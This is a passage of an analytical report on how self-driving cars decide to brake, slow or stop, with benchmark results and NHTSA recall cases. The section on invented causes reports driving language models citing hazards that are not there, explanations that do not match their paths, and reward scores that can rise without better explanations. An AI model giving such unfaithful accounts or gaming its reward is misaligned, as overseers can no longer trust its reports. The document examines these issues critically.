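The car clearly stayed on the road more often. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3% of 75 scenes, which NVIDIA advertises as a 25% reduction, but the difference is about one scene and the margins of error overlap. When NVIDIA counted only the close encounters that were the car's fault, the distance between events rose only from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometres.

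The simulator would also be a poor test of how the car responds to a traffic break. The other vehicles in the simulation repeat their recorded movements, so a patrol car would not swerve to block a gap. NVIDIA also excluded events in which the car was more than 4 metres from its recorded path, because the simulated images become unreliable there. An attempt to pass on the shoulder could easily take the car that far from its path.

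NVIDIA also tested the model in a car, which drove through city traffic without human intervention. *Alpamayo-R1* gives no mileage for these drives, and its illustrated example is a stop at a red light. The drives show that the model can run in a real car, but not how often it would fail.

Waymo has released a harder set of open-loop scenes, *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 4,021 driving clips, about 12 hours in total, of situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving, such as emergency vehicles blocking the road. Automatic searches of a 6.4-million-mile sample picked out 0.1% of the distance as rare, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that.

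Since there may be several good ways through a strange scene, people rated three possible paths for each one from 0 to 10. The model's path is then scored against each of them:

score = *r* × 0.1^max(*d* − 1, 0)

Here *r* is the human rating, and *d* is the distance between the two paths as a multiple of the allowed margin. At ordinary city speeds, the margin after three seconds is 1 metre sideways. A path 1.5 metres to the side of one rated 10 gets 10 × 0.1^0.5, or about 3.2, at three seconds. The benchmark uses the best match among the three rated paths and averages the results at three and five seconds. It then raises any score below 4 to 4, so even a turn in the wrong direction gets 4 out of 10.

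| Model | Generates reasoning text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.78 |
| HMVLM | Yes | 7.74 |
| DiffusionLTF | No | 7.72 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 |
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.54 |

A reasoning model came first, but UniPlan beat the other two reasoning models. Poutine's developers also used this score as a reward in training, and Xu and colleagues think this is the main reason Poutine gained more from that stage than AutoVLA did. The models' training data also differed, so the ranking is weak evidence for or against written reasoning. NVIDIA's comparison of one model with and without explanations is better evidence, though NVIDIA built the model.

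Waymo's baseline in this test is a simplified version of EMMA, a research model built on Google's Gemini that handles planning, object detection and road layout in one language-based system. The baseline leaves out EMMA's written reasoning and was trained on no driving data except the public clips, so its results don't show how well Waymo's robotaxis perform. It also uses only the current image from each camera, so it could not detect the weaving at a traffic break.

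### Invented causes and explanations that do not match

A language model can explain a scene fluently and still be wrong about it. *Alpamayo-R1* notes that a model trained only to imitate its examples may cite causes that aren't in the scene or miss real ones. In one example, the model described smooth traffic on a wet road with nothing to react to, although there were construction barriers ahead. If a model invented a wave from an officer at a traffic break, the car could drive through.

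To address this, NVIDIA trained the model further with rewards. Another AI model scored each explanation from 0 to 5 by how well it agreed with a reference explanation, and the average rose from 3.1 to 4.5. NVIDIA argues that such models judge driving explanations more reliably than they write them. That may be right, but the 4.5 comes from the same kind of scoring that the training rewarded, and a model can learn to score higher without giving better explanations.

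Even an accurate explanation is of little use if the car's actions don't match it. NVIDIA checked for mismatches by converting each path into simple actions, such as slowing or steering left, and comparing them with the explanation. The table shows how the results changed as the company added rewards.

| Training | Explanation score | Explanation matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
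| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for good explanations | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Added reward for matching the path | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Added reward for safe paths | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding good explanations alone made the explanations match the path less often. In one mismatch, the explanation correctly gave the plan as stopping and then continuing, but the path stopped halfway and didn't continue. The true mismatch rate may be somewhat lower than the table suggests, because text that the checking program couldn't interpret also counted as a mismatch. Rewarding matches clearly made them more common, but this doesn't prove that the explanation produced the path, since both could come from the same interpretation of the scene. The largest drop in close encounters came when NVIDIA penalised unsafe paths directly, after the explanation score had stopped improving.

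The written reasoning is useful even if it isn't the true cause of the car's planned path. If it includes "stay behind the patrol cars" but the path goes around them, a separate program can reject the path. NVIDIA lists such checks among the benefits of written reasoning.

### What a guarantee would have to cover

Sinha and colleagues prove that, with their two-speed design, the vehicle will never run out of fallbacks and will reach the one the slow model selects within a fixed period, provided that at least one fallback is available at the start and the slow model always responds in time. The proof also assumes that the planner predicts the vehicle's motion correctly and that the vehicle can remain safely in each fallback area. This last assumption may fail on a road, where a lorry could pull into the area a second later.

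The proof doesn't cover whether the model chooses well. In a test with written descriptions of hazards facing an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. In the other 11% of dangerous cases, it would have let the aircraft continue, and the planner would still have met all its guarantees. Sinha and colleagues leave for further work whether these choices are correct and what to do when an answer comes too late.

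A conventional safety check would not solve this problem either. A program that rejects any path leading to a collision can stop a car from driving into a gap in traffic that doesn't exist, but the gap at the traffic break was real. Until the officer moved, the Waymo could perhaps have driven through it without hitting anything. The danger was to whoever was clearing debris farther ahead, out of view.

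One sensible precaution is to let the reasoning model make the car more cautious but never less. The model could then cancel an overtaking manoeuvre but not authorise driving through a red light. If it gave a false explanation, the usual result would be a needless delay, although an unexpected stop on a freeway can be dangerous. This rule would have worked in the traffic break. At the Woodside fire, where the way out was to follow the police in the wrong direction, it would have left the car stranded until a person interpreted the scene for it.

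## When should the car keep going, slow down or stop?

Letting a reasoning model add caution but never remove it is a good rule only if extra caution does little harm, and it is often risky. A needless stop in fast traffic can cause a crash, so the car has to weigh the harm of braking unnecessarily against the harm of failing to brake when it needs to.

### The probability at which hard braking pays

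Let *p* be the probability that there is a real obstacle ahead. Let C_f be the cost of a needless hard stop and C_h the cost of a collision that braking would have prevented. If the car keeps going, its expected cost is *p* × C_h. If it brakes hard, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_f, because the stop is wasted whenever nothing was there. Braking is the cheaper choice when

*p* > C_f / (C_h + C_f)

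On the dark road, the probability of an obstacle was 0.18% when the radar picked up an echo and a camera with a clear view showed nothing. Whether the car should brake hard at that probability depends on how much worse a collision would be than a needless stop.

| A collision is worse than a needless stop by a factor of | Threshold | Choice at 0.18% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1% | Keep going |
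| 550 | 0.18% | Break-even |
| 1,000 | about 0.1% | Brake hard |

There were 18 stretches with an obstacle (0.18%) and 9,899 without. A car that braked hard at every stretch would make about 550 needless stops for each collision it prevented.

Nobody can look this factor up, and it changes from one moment to the next. On an empty road at night, a needless stop wastes a few seconds and perhaps spills a drink. With a motorcyclist close behind, it may cause a crash. If one in 50 needless hard stops caused a crash as bad as the one the car was trying to avoid, C_f would be at least a fiftieth of C_h, and the threshold would rise to about 2%. So the car has to detect what is behind it before choosing how to respond to an echo in front.

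Errors in *p* can also reverse the decision. With a factor of 200, the car should brake hard when *p* is above 0.5%. In the sensor example, the glare mistake gave a *p* of 0.18% instead of 0.8%, which would make the car keep going.

### Slowing has a lower threshold

The car doesn't have to choose between full speed and an emergency stop. Suppose that slowing gently costs a twentieth as much as a needless hard stop and would prevent half the harm if the obstacle is real. Slowing then beats keeping the same speed when

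*p* × ½C_h > (1 − *p*) × C_f / 20

If a collision is 100 times worse than a needless stop, the threshold for slowing is about 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold for hard braking. The option of slowing also raises the threshold for hard braking, because braking hard then prevents only the half of the harm that slowing would not.

| Factor | Keep going | Slow | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | below 0.1% | 0.1% to 1.9% | above 1.9% |
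| 1,000 | below 0.01% | 0.01% to 0.19% | above 0.19% |

At 0.18%, slowing is the best choice in both rows, though only narrowly in the second. The disagreement over whether a collision is 100 or 1,000 times worse matters much less once the car can choose to slow down.

### Stopping distance and the time left to look

Slowing also gives the car more time to gather readings before it has to commit itself. How much more depends on its stopping distance:

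*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes take effect and *a* the deceleration. The table uses *t* = 0.5 seconds and *a* = 6 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, though a good car can brake harder.

| Speed | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 6.7 m | 15.0 m | 22 m |
| 40 mph (64 km/h) | 8.9 m | 26.6 m | 36 m |
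| 50 mph (80 km/h) | 11.1 m | 41.2 m | 52 m |
| 65 mph (105 km/h) | 14.5 m | 70.4 m | 85 m |

The echo on the dark road is 90 metres away and the car is travelling at 80 km/h. If the car holds that speed, it has 38 metres, or 1.7 seconds, before it must brake hard to stop in time. If it immediately starts slowing at 2 m/s², it has 3.2 seconds. By then it is travelling at about 57 km/h and is 28 metres from the source of the echo, close enough that even dipped headlights should show something on the asphalt.

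One good camera reading at that distance could be enough to decide what the car should do. Assume the sensor figures from before, and that the new image is independent of the earlier one. If the camera now reports an object, the probability rises from 0.18% to about 13%. If it still reports nothing, the probability falls to about 0.04%. With a factor of 100, the car should brake hard in the first case and speed up again in the second.

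The same formula, solved for *v*, gives the highest speed at which the car can stop within the distance at which it detects an obstacle:

*v* = −*at* + √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*)

| Detection range | Dry road | Dry road, one extra second of checking | Wet road (*a* = 3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 30 km/h | 19 km/h | 23 km/h |
| 20 m | 46 km/h | 32 km/h | 34 km/h |
| 50 m | 78 km/h | 62 km/h | 57 km/h |
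| 90 m | 108 km/h | 90 km/h | 78 km/h |

"Detection range" here must mean the distance at which the evidence is strong enough to act on, which may be much shorter than the distance at which the sensor first receives an echo. If a lidar's beams are certain to hit a low strip of tyre only within 20 metres, a car relying on that sensor alone would be limited to 46 km/h. Driving that slowly on a motorway is itself dangerous. Developers therefore can't apply the rule to every conceivable object, and some risk from low debris remains at motorway speeds unless another sensor detects it sooner.

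Conditions can also shorten the range without the software accounting for it. On 20 June 2026, an empty car belonging to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. It then braked hard while trying to steer away, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Zoox recalled all 105 affected cars because the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. If the software doesn't recognise that smoke has shortened the range, nothing prompts it to slow the car until something solid appears.

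### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car that prepared for everything other road users could physically do, such as the lorry alongside swerving at any moment, would hardly move. To address this problem, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in a 2017 paper. Its rules require the car to prepare for the worst *reasonable* behaviour of others and set numerical limits on what counts as reasonable.

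The best-known rule concerns following distance. The car behind, at speed *v*₁, may still be accelerating at up to *α* during its response time *ρ*, after which it brakes at no less than *b*. The car in front, at speed *v*₂, brakes at no more than *B*. The smallest safe gap is

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*αρ*² + (*v*₁ + *αρ*)² / (2*b*) − *v*₂² / (2*B*)

or zero if this comes out negative. Take two cars at 80 km/h, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *α* = 2 m/s², *b* = 6 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². The formula gives 25 metres, less than half of the 52 metres needed to stop for a stationary object, because the car in front also needs room to stop.

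A similar rule covers sideways distance. When another road user is too close both lengthwise and sideways, the situation counts as dangerous and the car must make the prescribed response, usually braking. Other rules deal with right of way, cutting in and places with limited visibility. If every road user followed the rules and the assumed limits held, there would be no collisions of the kinds the rules cover. A program can check each planned path against the rules in a fraction of a second.

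Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is weak in corner cases because it starts from a list of objects with positions and speeds. An echo with a 0.18% chance of being real must be either included as an object or left out. If it is included, the car should already be stopping about 56 metres away; otherwise, RSS places no limit on the car. The braking threshold therefore has to be applied first, to determine whether the echo is included.

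The limits are assumptions too. If the car in front hits a concrete block, it stops far more sharply than 8 m/s², and 25 metres is not enough. A higher *B* would cover more such cases but leave larger gaps, and other drivers would keep merging into them.

### People the car cannot see yet

The car has to allow for people whom no sensor has detected. A planner can place an imaginary pedestrian at the edge of each blind area, assign them a plausible speed and check whether the car could still avoid them. If a child runs out from behind a parked car at 3 metres per second, and the moving car is passing 1.5 metres away from it, the child is in the moving car's path after half a second. The brakes need that half second to take effect, so the outcome depends largely on how fast the car was already travelling.

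In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). Waymo reported minor injuries.

With the delay and braking assumed above, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 8 metres. A car that started at 16 mph would have stopped just within that distance. Waymo's actual braking may have differed, so this calculation only illustrates how much a small difference in approach speed can matter.

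Waymo also said that its car hit the child at a much lower speed than an attentive human driver would have. That comparison covers only reactions after the child appeared. NHTSA (2026) opened an inquiry into whether the car had been cautious enough beforehand, given that it was drop-off time and that there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. All of these raise the probability that someone is about to step out, so a car should slow down more there than on an ordinary street, though slowing that much beside every parked vehicle would be intolerable.

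### When the likely harm is unknown

So far C_h has been a single number, but hitting a plastic bag costs nothing and hitting a person may kill them. Risk-weighted planning handles an unidentified object by adding up the possibilities:

expected harm = Σₖ P(class *k*) × harm from hitting *k* at the planned speed

The figures in this example are invented, and one unit of harm equals one needless hard stop.

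| Possible object | Probability | Harm at 80 km/h | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Cardboard box | 15% | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Strip of tyre | 4.9% | 20 | 0.98 |
| Person lying in the road | 0.1% | 5,000 | 5 |

The car should brake hard because the expected harm of driving over the object is about 6 units. The object is almost certainly harmless, but 5 of those units come from the one-in-a-thousand chance that it is a person.

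Halving the speed cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter. If harm falls in the same proportion, about 1.5 units remain, which is still more than with a hard stop. But if the chance that a person is present is one in 10,000, the total at full speed is about 1.6 units, and slowing reduces it to about 0.4, which makes slowing the best choice.

So the decision can depend on whether a very small probability is 0.1% or 0.01%, and classification software is bad at telling these apart. In the invented example, the network assigned a 93% probability to the mattress being a car, which left only 7% for everything else. A developer can respond by setting a minimum probability for "person" that only good evidence, such as a clear close-up image, can lower. Setting this minimum is as much a value judgment as a measurement, because it determines how many needless stops passengers and following drivers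 must put up with.

### What needless braking has cost

The largest public record of false alarms comes from assisted driving. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars for phantom braking, in which a car suddenly slows with nothing in front of it. The investigation began with 354 complaints and covered an estimated 416,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA's opening summary. When NHTSA closed it in June 2026, it had counted about 25,900 reports among 695,000 cars, after removing duplicates.

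The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds while traveling at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA identified no collisions. It closed the case because the hazard appeared low and reports had fallen to three in the first half of 2026, but it stated that the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

So many reports without a crash suggest that brief, moderate slowing does little harm, which supports a low threshold for it. But the Tesla drivers usually pressed the accelerator to cancel the braking, and a driverless car has nobody on board to do that.

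Robotaxis that braked hard have a worse record. NHTSA examined 7,632 hard-braking events at Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) concluded that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a cyclist, pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), hard braking at Zoox contributed to four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users. Three of them caused injuries.

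Ten crashes in 7,632 events is about one in 760. NHTSA counted the events whether or not the braking was appropriate, so if the ten crashes followed needless braking, the risk per needless stop was higher than that. If such a crash is as bad as the one the car was trying to avoid, C_f is at least C_h/760 and the threshold for hard braking is at least about 0.13%, even before counting discomfort or delay. The 0.18% on the dark road is only a little above this. Ten crashes in city traffic are a weak basis for a general figure, but they are evidence against treating a false alarm as almost harmless.

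Cruise disputed how serious the problem was, giving NHTSA data that it said proved its cars braked unexpectedly far less often than human drivers do, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024). NHTSA still asked for a recall, and Cruise filed one in August 2024 that covered all 1,194 of its cars. A low overall rate doesn't rule out a serious risk if the events cluster around people close behind the car, which is the situation the recall describes. The software could mispredict the path of a close follower, lose precision because the follower was so near the sensors, or react to a supposed risk ahead that had nothing to do with the follower.

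According to NHTSA (2025), Zoox's software also sometimes braked hard when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind. This was a mistake under the threshold formula, where C_h is the harm that braking would prevent. Braking makes a collision with someone approaching from behind more likely, so detecting the motorcyclist, even with certainty, is no reason to brake.

US rules include narrow tests for false alarms. The federal standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS No. 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, has two false-activation tests at 80 km/h. In one the car drives over a steel plate, and in the other it passes between two parked vehicles. In both, the system must add less than 0.25 *g* of braking (about 2.5 m/s²). This fits the lower threshold for gentle slowing, since the limit still allows some. The standard doesn't cover the cruise control in the Tesla inquiry, but a loss of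 15 mph in two seconds would be about 3.4 m/s², which is over the limit.

Two staged tests can reveal that a system always brakes for steel plates, but they can't measure how often a car will brake for a shadow in 100,000 kilometres of driving. A developer could also pass both tests by tuning the software for plates and parked cars.

### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed", according to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA. The car ended up in a creek (Transport Topics, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*).

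From 40 mph, the car needed about 36 metres to stop. The filing doesn't give the distance at which the car detected the water. But the car recognised the danger and slowed, so this was not simply a missed detection.

Slowing down is usually a good compromise because it reduces the harm from an impact and gives the sensors more time, but deep water removes most of both benefits. A lower speed makes the tyres less likely to lose contact with the road in shallow water, but entering slowly is little better than entering fast once the water is deep enough to lift the car. Getting closer doesn't reveal the depth either, because the sensors measure the surface. The extra time is useful only if the car uses it to gather other evidence, such as a map of road heights or a vehicle ahead that is getting through. Without that evidence, the car should stop before the water's edge, since it may be unable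 to reverse out.

Suppose the car estimates a 10% chance that the water is too deep. Slowing down and driving in would barely reduce that risk, and stopping would be the right choice even if losing the car were only ten times worse than a needless stop. The decision is harder for developers when the chance is low, because heavy rain leaves standing water all over a city, and a fleet that stopped at every large puddle would block traffic in the middle of a storm.

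Waymo left the field for the cause blank but said the defect was limited to "higher speed roadways". This suggests two possible explanations, which call for different fixes. The software may have given more weight to the danger of stopping where following drivers don't expect it, or the car may have had less time to assess the water at that speed.

On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes. This interim remedy did not change how a car decides what to do when it reaches floodwater. Such restrictions are worthwhile because they make cars less likely to encounter floods, but they depend on a good forecast. Waymo later recalled 3,791 vehicles, and NHTSA (2026), in its acknowledgement of the recall, told the company that it still had to describe a final remedy.

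A month later, on 20 May, another empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. The flooding had begun before the National Weather Service sent a flash-flood alert. Rachel Knudsen, a passenger in a different car, said that it passed one pool of water but slowed less than she expected before hitting a second, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that her car had also tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park.

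Waymo paused its service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, as it had already done in San Antonio. It told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that weather alerts were only one of its inputs, but did not answer a question about flooding from a burst water main. A burst main would not trigger a weather alert, so the car would have to decide correctly when it reached the water.

### The stopped school bus

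In the flood, the car responded too weakly to a hazard. In Waymo's school-bus recall, it correctly stopped but then moved again to get out of the bus's way. Drivers in all 50 US states must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

The feature behind this behaviour had been in the software for some time without causing trouble. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The feature then began to misclassify waiting cars as obstructions. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the behaviour.

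The prediction was wrong, but a better-designed planner would have made the error harmless. Waiting behind a school bus delays the car by a minute or two. The stop arm is also strong evidence that children may be crossing where the sensors can't detect them, so the possible harm from passing is far larger than the delay. A planner that adds up weighted penalties can still choose to pass if one of the numbers is badly off, as happened here. It is safer to treat the stop arm as a constraint, so that the planner first discards every path that passes the bus while the lights are flashing and then compares penalties only among the remaining paths. Waymo's remedy is a step toward this, because the updated software no longer prioritizes clearing the way for other vehicles over staying stopped for the bus.

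Constraints also need an order of priority, and putting the nearest hazard first can steer a car towards a worse one. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways. According to NHTSA (2026), this was partly because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

Waymo finished installing the school-bus fix on 17 November 2025. The Austin school district told CBS News that Waymo received its 20th citation of the school year after the fix, by 1 December. In its filing, Waymo linked only 12 citations to the behaviour, so at least eight of Austin's 20 must have had another cause or no confirmed one. Waymo also wrote that its engineers found the fault while looking into "increased rates" of passing stopped buses, which implies that some cars had been passing them before the increase.

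On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the remedy worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency also wants to identify the causes of the later incidents. At least one incident, in January 2026, involved a remote worker, so some causes may lie outside the planner.

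The fix did not stop all the incidents, but it may have reduced them, even though most came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the inquiry. If the fix had changed nothing and the cars had kept encountering buses at the same rate, over four-fifths of the incidents would have come after it, even excluding the summer holidays. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation, and schools were closed for part of that time.

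## How safe is stopping?

After a minimal risk manoeuvre, a car usually stays where it is until somebody repairs it, tows it or supplies the information it needs to continue. Other traffic has to get past it in the meantime, so where it stops can matter as much as whether it stops. A car waiting behind a school bus, by contrast, can leave as soon as the bus driver folds away the stop arm.

### Choosing a place to stop

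The car has four main options, and the ones that end in the best places usually demand the most driving on the way.

| Manoeuvre | What the car must still be able to do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in its lane | Brake and hold the lane for a few seconds | A vehicle behind may hit it |
| Pull over to the shoulder or kerb | Find a free space and detect anyone alongside | It may hit a cyclist or a parked car on the way |
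| Leave at the next exit | Drive almost normally for a minute or more | The fault may get worse before it arrives |
| Limp on slowly to a depot | Drive at reduced speed, perhaps for many minutes | Faster traffic closes in from behind |

A car may need the sensors that have failed in order to pull over safely. If mud covers the sensors on the right-hand side, the car can't check the cycle lane it would have to cross to reach the kerb. It can still stop in its lane by following the path it planned from its last good readings, because hard braking from 80 km/h takes less than four seconds. Those readings are less reliable for a longer manoeuvre such as pulling over, since a cyclist could arrive alongside in the meantime.

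Cruise ranked faults by how well the car could still drive, according to a report by the engineering firm Exponent that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. With a harmless fault, the car finished its shift. With a tolerable fault in a safety system, it finished the trip under tighter limits and went back for repair. More serious faults made it pull over. If the main driving system had partly failed, a second system slowed the car gradually while steering it out of places such as intersections. The car stopped quickly in its lane only when the main system had failed completely.

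This ranking goes by the condition of the car, but the best choice also depends on the road. The danger lasts for as long as the car stands there:

total risk = risk of the manoeuvre + risk per minute once stopped × minutes until the car is gone

The invented figures below assume a wait of 30 minutes.

| Road and manoeuvre | Risk of the manoeuvre | Risk per minute stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
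| Motorway, stop in lane | 2 | 3 | 92 |
| Motorway, pull onto the shoulder | 6 | 0.2 | 12 |
| Motorway, leave at the next exit | 15 | 0.01 | 15.3 |
| City street, stop in lane | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| City street, pull over | 1 | 0.02 | 1.6 |

If a failed side sensor makes pulling over on the city street five times as risky, the total for pulling over rises to 5.6, and stopping in the lane becomes the better choice. On the motorway, the same failure would raise the total for the shoulder from 12 to 36, which is still far below 92. A long wait can also change which option is best. If the recovery truck takes two hours, the total is 30 for the shoulder and about 16 for the exit.

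Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous because other drivers don't expect it. Research cited by Exponent found that drivers take about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver who responds after 2.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 143 metres to stop from 65 mph, compared with 49 metres from 30 mph. Even so, UN Regulation 157, the international rule for Level 3 cars, allows a stop in the lane if the person in the driver's seat doesn't take over.

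### Braking, steering and power after a fault

If a lorry's brakes lose air pressure, strong springs clamp them on. Engineers call this kind of design fail-safe, because the fault itself puts the machine in a state where it doesn't have to do anything more. But the springs stop the lorry in whatever lane it is using. To reach the shoulder, a vehicle has to be fail-operational, which means it keeps working long enough after a fault to finish the manoeuvre.

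In an ordinary car, the driver provides much of this backup. If the power assistance fails, the driver can still brake and steer with more effort. A driverless car needs a second machine for each of these jobs. A typical design has two units that can each apply the brakes, and a steering motor with two sets of windings and two controllers. It also has two power supplies, kept apart so that a short circuit in one doesn't drain the other. A backup computer needs its own connection to enough sensors to find a way to the roadside.

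Even an emergency stop needs steering. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide, on a bend with a radius of 500 metres. If the steering fails and the car goes straight, it starts to leave the lane after about 30 metres. At 105 km/h the car covers that distance in roughly a second, but it needs about 70 metres to stop under hard braking.

The backup must also keep working until the car has stopped. Pulling over from 105 km/h with gentle braking takes about 15 seconds, while driving 2 kilometres to an exit at 50 km/h takes nearly two and a half minutes. If the backup is equally likely to fail at any moment, it is about ten times as likely to fail on the way to the exit as while pulling over. As with Mobileye's two sensing systems, the calculation assumes that a single cause, such as water in a shared connector, can't disable both the main unit and the backup.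 The car must also test the backup regularly to detect any failure before the backup is needed.

### A shuttle and a reversing truck

A vehicle can end up in a dangerous position even when its equipment works perfectly. On 8 November 2017, a Navya shuttle in Las Vegas was carrying seven passengers and an attendant on its first day of public service when it came upon a delivery truck backing into an alley. NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019) describes the collision that followed.

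The shuttle detected the truck 45 metres away and tracked it continuously. It began to slow at 30 metres, because Navya had programmed it to stop 3 metres from any obstacle in its path. When it was 3.1 metres away and barely moving, the attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution. He and the passengers waved, and he slapped the window to get the truck driver's attention. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's right front tyre hit it. Nobody was hurt, and both vehicles stayed in service.

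The truck driver told investigators that he had noticed the shuttle, although Scientific American's *Redefining “Safety” for Self-Driving Cars* attributed the collision to his not noticing it. He assumed it would stop a "reasonable" distance away, then turned to watch a pedestrian in the alley. The shuttle detected the truck correctly but did not allow for the room the truck needed. A gap of 3 metres is enough for a parked obstacle, but the front of a reversing truck swings sideways as the driver steers.

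The shuttle also had few ways to correct this. It could not leave its mapped path by itself, and it had no steering wheel or pedals. The attendant could have used a hand-held controller to sound the horn or move the shuttle, but the controller was in a storage compartment. He said he had considered manual mode but had very little time, and that the mode was not meant for emergencies.

The NTSB named the truck driver's reversing and what he expected the shuttle to do as the probable cause, and listed as a contributing factor that the attendant could not take manual control. Police cited the driver for backing into a one-way alley. Keolis, which ran the service, then told attendants to keep the controller within reach. A horn would probably have been the simplest remedy. The truck was moving slowly, so the shuttle might also have avoided the collision by backing up, but only if the road behind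 it was clear.

### The Cruise car that moved again

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco crossed 5th Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal and paused in the lane next to a driverless Cruise car. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. Exponent reconstructed the events from the Cruise car's data.

| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
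|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, at the last moment when braking could have prevented contact |
| 0.25 before | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 after | It comes to its first stop |
| 1.83 after | It sets off again to pull over |
| 5.8 after | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
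| 8.8 after | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian, and that an attentive human driver probably couldn't have either. Dragging her was a separate error. The software worked out the point of contact from the tracked object's position just before impact. The lidar sensors it relied on could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

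The software would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but it responded less severely to a side impact, by trying to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot and the car drove on at up to 7.7 mph.

A better label for the pedestrian would not have helped, because after a collision the software already treated anything that wasn't a motor vehicle or other large object as a person. That is a sensible default for an unidentified object, but the software chose its manoeuvre based on its estimate of where she was, which could still be wrong.

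A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. The car finally stopped because her body resisted its movement, one rear wheel turned differently from the others, and a monitor for equipment faults registered the difference as a fault in the car.

Exponent added that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. This suggests that after any contact that might involve a person, the car should stay still until someone has checked underneath and around it, unless staying there is plainly more dangerous. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a collision to get them out of traffic, which is reasonable when the collision is minor. In its recall filing with NHTSA, Cruise acknowledged that a car could wrongly pull over after hitting a pedestrian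 low on the ground. The recall affected 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA, and California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permit.

Cruise hired Exponent and supplied the data, so the report is not fully independent. Its main findings are still credible, partly because they are so unfavourable to Cruise's software.

### Waymo cars in the power cut

Two years later, cars that stayed still caused problems for other people. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker first, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late.

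*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) uses figures disclosed by Waymo to report that 829 of the company's cars were operating in the affected area and that they stalled for more than two minutes 1,593 times, an average of nearly twice per car. In 96% of these cases, the car eventually continued without anyone retrieving it. Waymo claimed confidentiality for the locations and durations, so the city can't tell how many of the stops lasted three minutes and how many lasted an hour.

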